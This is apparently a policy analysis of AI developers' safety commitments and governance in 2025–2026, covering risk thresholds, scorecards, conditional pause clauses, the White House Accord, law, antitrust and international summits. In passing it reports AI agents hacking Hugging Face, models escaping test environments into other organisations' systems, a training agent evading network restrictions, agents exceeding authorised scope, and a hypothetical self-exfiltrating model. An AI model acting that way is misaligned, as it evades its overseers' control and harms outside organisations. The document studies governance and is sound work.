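| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | A substantial gain, for instance from new weapon designs or much faster existing processes |

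The lower levels, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CBRN-3, look very similar but differ in what they cover. A model that could help a biology graduate grow a known pathogen, but gave no useful help with releasing it, could reach High and fall short of CBRN-3, which also mentions deployment. A model that helped only with radiological weapons could reach CBRN-3 but would fall outside OpenAI's biological and chemical category. OpenAI also measures the help against what people could do with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's definition gives no date, and a company that compared its model with the latest search engines and rival chatbots would find a smaller gain.

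At the higher levels, the two companies were worried about different people. A model that let one gifted scientist design a highly dangerous new pathogen would be Critical, but it might not reach CBRN-4, because it might add little to a state laboratory that already employs such scientists. A model that greatly sped up a state's production of a known nerve agent might reach CBRN-4 without being Critical, because the weapon isn't new and people still do the work. Neither company's level is consistently stricter, so one can't be translated into the other.

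Microsoft and OpenAI both use risk levels called High and Critical, but they define them differently. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, which would be closer to High at OpenAI. If Microsoft announced a Critical model and OpenAI a High one, a minister could easily misjudge which was more dangerous.

Companies could all sign an agreement to act when a model "reaches a dangerous level", follow it honestly and still stop at different points. A straightforward test would be to give every company's evaluators the same set of models and see whether they reach the same decision about each. This would measure agreement on thresholds far better than comparing definitions. If two companies agreed on whether eight of ten models needed extra safeguards and disagreed on the other two, their S score would be 0.6.

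### Scores of actual conduct

Researchers use scorecards to try to measure what companies do. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight promises that American developers began making to the Biden administration in 2023. They broke each promise into specific actions and looked for public evidence of each one. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

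The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. In METR's comparison, 11 of 12 policies promised such security. The samples and dates differ, but the gap is very large. Part of it must be due to secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public and got credit only for what they disclosed. A low score can therefore mean weak security or just silence. Either way, outsiders have little basis for believing this promise.

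The best-known repeated scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

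The grades also vary a lot by subject. Converted to numbers, the nine companies' grades average 1.6 for sharing information and 0.4 for existential safety, which concerns preparations for AI that could threaten humanity. Six companies got an F for existential safety, and none did better than a D+. Companies evidently find it easier to publish information than to convince experts that they could control a much more capable system.

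The top three companies in the Future of Life Institute's ratings seem to have moved closer together since July 2025, and SpaceXAI further away. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76 and SpaceXAI 1.23. Over the following year, the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind shrank from 0.88 to 0.65, while SpaceXAI fell from a D to an F. Stricter grading wouldn't easily explain why SpaceXAI's score fell while three other companies' scores rose.

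These changes are still hard to interpret because the scorecard itself changed. The number of companies rose from seven to nine, and the number of indicators per subject went from five in 2025 to between four and ten in 2026. Google DeepMind's gain of 0.25 could come from better conduct or from new questions that suit it.

A scorecard measures the quality of companies' safety practices rather than their agreement. Two companies could both get a C for different practices, one for testing carefully but publishing little, the other for publishing a lot about weak tests. The index also gives credit for written commitments, so a well-written safety framework raises a company's grade whether or not the company follows it.

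The nearest equivalent for governments is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August. Most have institutions in place but are weaker at testing models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Unlike signatures, these findings are evidence about whether governments could carry out a shared rule, but they aren't evidence that governments want the same rule, since two governments could be equally prepared to enforce opposite policies.

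### A measure that would follow the group over time

None of these measures tracks agreement within the leading group over time. UN ideal points are consistent from year to year but leave out companies and nearly all AI policy. METR has repeated its comparison, but the number of policies grew from three to 12, and none is Chinese. The AI Safety Index comes closest because it includes Chinese developers and appears regularly, but its questions change and it doesn't measure agreement. The World Internet Conference has published one edition of a planned annual series. The studies by CSIS, Singer, and Wang and colleagues each describe a single period.

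A suitable measure would score the same actors on the same rules at fixed intervals. The actors could be the five leading American developers and four Chinese ones, such as Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Governments would need a separate list, because they usually don't train frontier models. Scoring could start in May 2024, when companies made the Seoul commitments, and repeat every six months until November 2026, which would give six dates.

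At each date, scorers would give each company two marks between 0 and 1 for every rule, one for what it has promised and one for what it has done. They would also give each rule a weight w for how much it costs a company to follow. The agreement between two companies with marks a and b is then

Σ w × min(a, b) ÷ Σ w × max(a, b),

added up over all the rules. With equal weights and marks of only 0 or 1, this is the Jaccard overlap, so companies don't get credit for ignoring the same rule.

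Suppose two companies promise to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, admit outside testers before a release, and delay any release that fails its tests. These promises have weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, respectively. On the first date, one company keeps all four promises and the other keeps all but the last. By the second date, the first company has also stopped delaying releases that fail their tests.

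| | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in words | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement in deeds, equal weights | 75% | 100% |
| Agreement in deeds, costly choices weighted | 50% | 100% |
| Average share of weighted promises kept | 75% | 50% |

Agreement in conduct rises to 100% because every company now breaks the rule as the second one did. Roughly the same thing happened when the United States and Britain both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes and so remained in agreement. Any measure of agreement must therefore be reported alongside how well states and firms follow the rule, or a rule that everyone has abandoned will count as a success. The lowest score should also be reported, since for some dangers the least careful developer matters more than the average.

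The weights are a matter of judgement. If delaying a release had a weight of 8 instead of 4, agreement in deeds on the first date would be 33% instead of 50%. Scorers should fix the weights before they look at any company's record and publish the results for several sets of weights. They should also record whether the situation a promise covers has ever arisen. A company that has never had a model fail its tests has neither kept nor broken its promise to delay releasing such a model.

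Much of the necessary information is private. When scorers can't find out whether a company kept a promise, they could calculate the result twice, once assuming that it did and once assuming that it didn't. In the example, if scorers didn't know whether the second company delayed its release, agreement on the first date would be between 50% and 100%. Reporting that wide range is more honest than treating secrecy as failure, and it would also show which facts embedded evaluators most need to make public. According to CNA, the Accord's six signatories are to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Publishing the results could narrow the range for those companies.

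Six dates are too few to prove that agreement makes rules last, particularly as all nine companies react to the same events, but they could still show whether promises or conduct change first. If companies begin to disagree about a rule before they stop following it, that would suggest their agreement had been sustaining it. If they follow it less closely while their promises stay the same, competition is the likelier cause. Existing scorecards can't distinguish these cases because they combine promises and conduct in one grade.

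The choice of scorers would matter almost as much as the formula. Chinese companies have little reason to accept scores from an American campaign group, and American companies would distrust scores produced in Beijing. The World Internet Conference's report had one lead author from Beijing and another from Cambridge, so joint work is possible. Two teams could score the same evidence separately and publish every disagreement.

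## Whether companies keep their promises under competitive pressure

AI developers began publishing safety promises in 2023. Since then, several have had to choose between breaking a promise and delaying a model while rivals moved ahead. Their choices are better evidence of whether companies keep their promises than a score that combines what companies say with what they do.

### The Seoul commitments

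In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they promised to assess their models' risks at every stage, set thresholds for the most severe risks, and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they would publish safety frameworks as well. According to Longterm Wiki, later additions brought the number of signers to 20, and the frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

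METR found frameworks from 12 companies in December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the British research group GovAI, gave the same total in early 2026. At most 12 of the 20 signers had therefore kept their promise to publish, many months after the deadline. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the first 16 signers, had not. Some other signers, such as IBM and Samsung, are far from the frontier, so it matters less whether they published.

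Publishing a policy was also an easier promise to keep than halting development. The Seoul signers had promised to halt if they couldn't control the risks, but only eight of the 12 policies contained conditions for doing so. Each company also set its own thresholds, so it could avoid ever having to stop by setting them high.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under a new condition described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably meaning more protective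 than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, judged that the framework as a whole wasn't much of a commitment and noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond if a model reached Critical, the framework's highest level of danger. OpenAI had to face that question in August 2026.

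Anthropic had included a similar clause earlier, which Williams and Freund trace through each version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

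Few people noticed these clauses because the main text sounded firm. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards that the whole industry would need, but Anthropic adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes two situations in which it will still delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up the work of a large, top-tier research team:

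- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match their safeguards, and will delay until it can.

Neither promise applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

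Anthropic softened this slightly afterwards. By July, it had stated in the appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases too. In its change log, Anthropic describes the April revision that first addressed the point as mostly a clarification. The July wording leaves the decision to Anthropic, so it doesn't restore the old promise.

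### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

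Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in a post announcing the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to implement some of the old policy's safeguards. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from security agencies.

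Williams and Freund also point out that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force Anthropic to pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. They think it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to retain a promise it won't keep. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

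These are serious reasons, but competition was only part of the explanation, and some of that competition was hypothetical. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It weakened the promise because it expected rivals to defect. A group can therefore lose a rule before anyone breaks it, and an observer who only counts breaches would miss the loss.

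Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. By July, scorecard reviewers had found weaker pause commitments at four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. But OpenAI had adopted its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic can't have started the trend alone. All four companies may have been reacting to the same competition.

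### When such clauses help, and when they spread a breach

A conditional clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival does, can discourage companies from dropping theirs, much as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game. A company considering dropping its safeguards knows that its competitors will relax theirs too, so it gains less of an advantage. The clause also lets a company keep most of its policy after a rival's breach, whereas a stricter policy might have forced it to abandon the whole policy.

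One developer dropping its safeguards can set off a chain reaction. Suppose one of five developers drops its safeguards, and a second will relax its own once one rival has, a third once two have, a fourth once three have, and the fifth once four have. All five soon relax their safeguards. If the second company had instead promised to keep its safeguards until two rivals relaxed theirs, nobody would have followed the first, so the wording of one company's promise can determine the outcome for the whole industry.

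Mistakes can start the same chain. If five companies each judge the safeguards of the other four, they make 20 judgements. If each judgement has a 2% chance per year of wrongly finding a rival careless, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. If careful checking cuts the error rate to 0.5%, that chance falls to about 10%. OpenAI's promise to confirm the change and announce it publicly is therefore the most valuable part of its clause, since it gives the accused company a chance to reply.

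Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards and let the company relax them if a rival was careless. Its newer clause begins with less demanding safeguards and adds stricter ones if Anthropic has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. Such evidence is hard to get, and Anthropic warns in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to know whether the clause applies. If Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting the evidence for each of four rivals, it would get it for all four only 24% of the time. Five careful companies with clauses like this could all hold back from stricter safeguards because none had strong evidence that the others were careful.

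Whether a rival's carelessness justifies relaxing also depends on the type of danger. If one capable model has no safeguards, hackers will use it, and strict safeguards on the others prevent less harm. Accidents caused by a company's own agents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are different because every careless company adds to the risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance per year of a serious accident and a careless one has a 5% chance. With one careless developer out of five, the chance of at least one accident is about 9%. If the other four relax in response, it rises to 23%. Competition is therefore a weak excuse for loose control of a company's own agents. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference. The company expects to meet its recommended standard against sabotage by its own models whatever its rivals do, although it doesn't guarantee this.

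### The restraint of July to September 2026

Companies held back several times in the summer of 2026, despite clauses like these and close competition among several developers. Agreement among the companies explains only some of this restraint.

OpenAI acted first. In August, it announced that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped much of the research on Astra, its next model, until that research could meet a tougher security standard, because it thought Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said teams couldn't continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however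 long that took.

The pause came more than three weeks before Amodei's essay on pacing, so the September pledges can't have caused it. OpenAI denied that it was reacting only to Hugging Face, but Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company acknowledged the attack had shown its safety assumptions were too weak. The attack had also exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations, so fear of liability may have contributed. After the attack, caution, legal risk and concern for its reputation all gave OpenAI reason to pause, and we can't tell from the pause alone which mattered most.

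Anthropic's restraint in August has a similar explanation. It announced in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It took these steps because its models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. By September, Mascellino reports, Anthropic had disclosed four such cases.

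The pledge on embedded evaluators, which Anthropic made on 12 September and OpenAI matched, is the best candidate for real agreement. No new incident that day explains the timing, and the repeated game predicts that a company will match its rival's offer. But the offer was also good publicity and easy to make. Both companies were much slower to carry out the pledge than to make it, and by December neither had given the evaluators all the access it had promised.

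By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Yet he also said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can thus hold back a model without supporting a collective rule, so Meta's delay would be poor evidence that it would join a coordinated slowdown.

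Later that month OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts link the pause to incidents. The September pledges may have made OpenAI's decision easier, but no other company paused with it.

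OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. Self-interest is enough to explain the decision, because business customers would be reluctant to trust such a model with their systems and OpenAI could face claims if the model did damage. OpenAI still showed restraint, because it gave up a planned release on the basis of its own tests, before the model had done any reported harm to outsiders.

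Incidents therefore explain the timing of most of these decisions better than agreement does. This weakens the view that a united group produces restraint, but it also weakens the simplest version of the racing view, in which nobody stops alone. The evidence against the racing view is stronger if a company risked losing more ground by pausing. The August pause lasted two weeks, about a fifteenth of the seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones, so it could hardly have lost the lead to a Chinese company, though American rivals were much closer. The September pause had no fixed end. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI later cited it as a case of putting safety first despite losing ground to competitors. However, OpenAI had an interest in making the sacrifice look large.

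OpenAI mentioned the pause in a proposal of 30 November that asks leading developers to adopt common limits. Before crossing each new threshold of capability, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with proof that it could monitor its systems. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It wants common rules so that careful companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage. A company that had lost little by stopping alone would have less reason to ask for this. This suggests that a frightening incident can make one company stop for weeks, but that staying cautious for longer will require its rivals to be cautious too.

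### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the leading American companies' next joint promise. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models don't enter other systems in unintended ways.
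2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal way to enforce it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord defers legislation, which may make sense "over time".

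The accord requires less than the Seoul commitments in one important respect. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they couldn't control. Under the accord, they must find and fix problems but don't have to hold back a model in the meantime. But the accord also provides for outside audits and a board committee, which could make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own rules.

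The audits' value depends on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or keep the biggest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

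On 3 December the administration met the companies and announced dates, which Reuters reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

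These are the accord's first checkable promises, and none of the deadlines has passed yet. Companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is an awkward order. The wording is weakest for the board review, which the companies only "aim" to hold. The announced dates cover only setting up the system, so a company could meet all three without finishing an audit or publishing results that show whether its controls work.

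### What law adds

Law can support a promise by removing the excuse that a rival broke it first. The clearest case is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's company, then called xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

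Four of the five leading American developers accepted the safety chapter. Meta turned down a code linked to a law but later signed an accord with no penalty, which suggests that it objected partly to enforceability. The Act still applies to Meta, though, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on developers whether or not they signed the code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

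The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Can it require a company to hold back a model? | Does a rival's carelessness loosen it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes, above thresholds the company sets | Not explicitly | None |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Yes | Yes, after a public announcement | None of its own |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | If it leads clearly, or if its rivals are all careful | Yes | None of its own |
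| White House Accord | No | Not explicitly | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by order of the Commission | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

A fine of this size won't deter every breach. If a company expects an even chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is 1.5% of its annual turnover, or about five and a half days of revenue. That is enough to stop a company from skipping tests just to save money, but may not be if it believes leadership depends on the next model. The power to withdraw a model from the European market is a stronger threat.

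American states have gone further on audits than the federal government. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Together, these laws address two weaknesses of the accord, which lets companies leave without penalty and doesn't say who may audit them. Congress is considering a bill with similar requirements, the FRONTIER Act. It is too early to say whether the state laws change what companies do.

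California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish a framework for severe risks, a formerly voluntary practice that Anthropic's first policy helped to spread. Companies can still weaken their frameworks, but they can't drop them. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate document, so changing its voluntary policy doesn't automatically change what it has told regulators.

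Existing consumer law could also give voluntary promises some force. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies. A company that advertises a safety policy and secretly ignores it might be deceiving its customers. The risk of enforcement would encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less or to replace "will" with "may".

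### What competition law allows

Companies that want to slow down together face the opposite problem, because agreeing to do so may violate competition law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes paid subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers' main evidence is the public support Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave the essay on the day it appeared. The subscribers also cite the July open letter.

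The plaintiffs object to "competitors" who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

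In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court replied that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could argue that their case is different, but a promise to slow down together looks similar to the engineers' ban.

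The plaintiffs must still prove an agreement. Companies may legally reach the same decision separately, even after reading one another's statements. OpenAI and Anthropic paused different work at different times, each after its own incidents, so their conduct in August looks more like separate decisions than a plan. Those facts would help the companies in court.

Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute wouldn't be enough, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Lasting protection would probably need an act of Congress. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has warned companies against using safety to win rules that shut out competitors. Crowell & Moring warns that even the accord's regular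 meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, although the president signed the accord.

Competition law therefore affects some forms of restraint much more than others. A company that pauses alone takes little legal risk, and one that publishes a policy of matching its rivals' safeguards probably doesn't take much more, unless it has privately arranged this with them. Sharing information about incidents is fairly safe if companies leave out prices and release plans. Agreeing on a joint speed limit or a delay is the riskiest, and the models of racing suggest that this kind of restraint matters most. This gives companies another reason to prefer conditional clauses to a direct agreement, despite the weaknesses of those clauses.

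### Plans that stop at the company's door

Company policies also contain little about what developers should do together after something goes wrong. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies work well for controlling a single company's releases but prepare the company poorly for a crisis involving several organisations. One example is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but doesn't go on to improve itself. No policy sets out who should warn whom, which services should shut down, or whether other developers should stop similar work.

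Mengesha attributes this to incentives, since preparing for a shared emergency benefits everyone but the company that prepares bears the cost. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments where players must jointly pay to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses when they don't know where the danger begins, even though they would all prefer to cooperate. AI developers face this uncertainty too. Anthropic, for example, found that it often couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold.

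Other fields have prepared better for emergencies. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for classifying nuclear accidents. Mengesha proposes a similar registry for AI, run by a public authority. Independent experts would write emergency scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps.

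The events of 2026 support the diagnosis. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone what to stop and when to restart. Neither had a public plan from which its rivals could learn what to expect. In its appendix, Anthropic does say when it would delay a model or match its rivals' safeguards, but not what it would do after an accident. A useful plan would also commit companies to specific steps in an emergency.

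The remedy is untested, but it would have a legal advantage because companies would file plans with a public authority instead of negotiating with one another. They might still need legal protection if the plans included coordinated pauses. Mengesha also suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. The accord has no such penalty for breaking a promise. Developers would probably resist, because a precise public trigger would take away their freedom to decide later, which they value most when a rival is close behind.

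## Whether governments can agree on safety while they compete

A public registry of emergency plans, like the one Mengesha proposes, would cover only companies in the countries that set it up. But an accident at one AI developer could damage networks in several countries within hours. Governments would need to warn one another quickly, and they would have to agree beforehand on which accidents are serious enough to require a warning.

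The United States has discussed AI safety with its partners since 2023 and now discusses it with China too, but the obstacles to agreement differ. Many of its partners depend on American models and want more oversight of them than the US government does. China builds its own models and has reason to see American rules as an attempt to hold it back.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) describes how Britain, with strong American support, drew attention to misuse and loss of control of frontier models. The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that acknowledged these dangers but contained no specific promises. Only a smaller group, without China, endorsed government testing of new models.

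At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the partners agreed to create the network of safety institutes. More than two dozen governments also promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit, in Paris. China took part but didn't sign.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds that governments could use to decide when a model is too dangerous. France and India, its co-hosts, had widened the agenda, and they called the final text a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A passage quoted by ThePrint lists safety as one of nine concerns, along with gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes for RUSI that organisations had to use hotels around the city to present their work on security threats and company safety frameworks. eTrade for all defends the summit for turning the debate towards innovation and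 the public good, which may have been worth doing.

China, India and the European Union supported the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The United States and Britain both refused, which made their positions look closer than they were. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical detail on governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

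A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a non-binding declaration. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He evidently saw no conflict between the two, which suggests that the declaration required very little.

| Meeting | Main text | United States | Britain | China |
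|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Warning about frontier risks | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Network of institutes, work on thresholds | Signed | Signed | Didn't sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Broad declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, November 2026 | Evaluation, warnings and responsibility | Attended, didn't sign | Attended, lists conflict | Didn't sign |

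Washington and Beijing both signed only the texts from Bletchley and New Delhi, neither of which gave them anything in particular to do.

After the Paris summit, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* discussed a proposal to split future summits into two tracks, one for the dangers of frontier models and one for the benefits of AI. The New Delhi summit kept a single broad agenda. The small meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron held in November 2026 came closer to a separate safety track, but by then the United States was unwilling to sign.

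### What the safety institutes kept doing

Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes and cut some of the institutes' tasks. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it told the staff to concentrate on national security and crime, and to leave out bias and free speech. That June, the US Commerce Department gave the American institute a similar list, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and also asked it to assess foreign models. In December 2025 the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Japan still calls its institute an AI Safety Institute.

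The testing continued in 2025, when members of the network ran a joint exercise on AI agents. That September, OpenAI credited the American institute with finding two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker hijack it about half the time. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July 2026.

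Testing probably survived because it served both the old purpose and the new ones. Governments want to know what a model can do whether they care about catastrophe or about Chinese competition. The assessment of Kimi K3 was useful for both, so it is only moderate evidence that Washington and London agree on safety. The partners still don't have the common thresholds promised in Seoul more than two years ago. Those thresholds served only the old purpose, and they might have required a government to act against its own companies.

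Joint work can also stop suddenly. In June 2026 the American directive on Anthropic's models cut off everyone abroad, including allied institutes. The institutes had kept working together through two changes of name, but they still lost access to the models they needed to test.

### Who signed in Paris

About 50 people joined Macron's meeting on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain took part, according to the French presidency's list in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call.

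Government.nl lists nine governments as signatories, but the Prime Minister of Canada names only six of them: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc gave the same six the following evening. The nine on the Dutch list are France and the eight governments whose leaders attended, so Dutch officials may have used a list of participants by mistake.

Japan, at least, should not be on the list of endorsers. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan decided not to join. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said on 10 November that the government was still considering its response and that it was too early to settle on one approach. Global News also mistakenly counted Japan among the endorsers.

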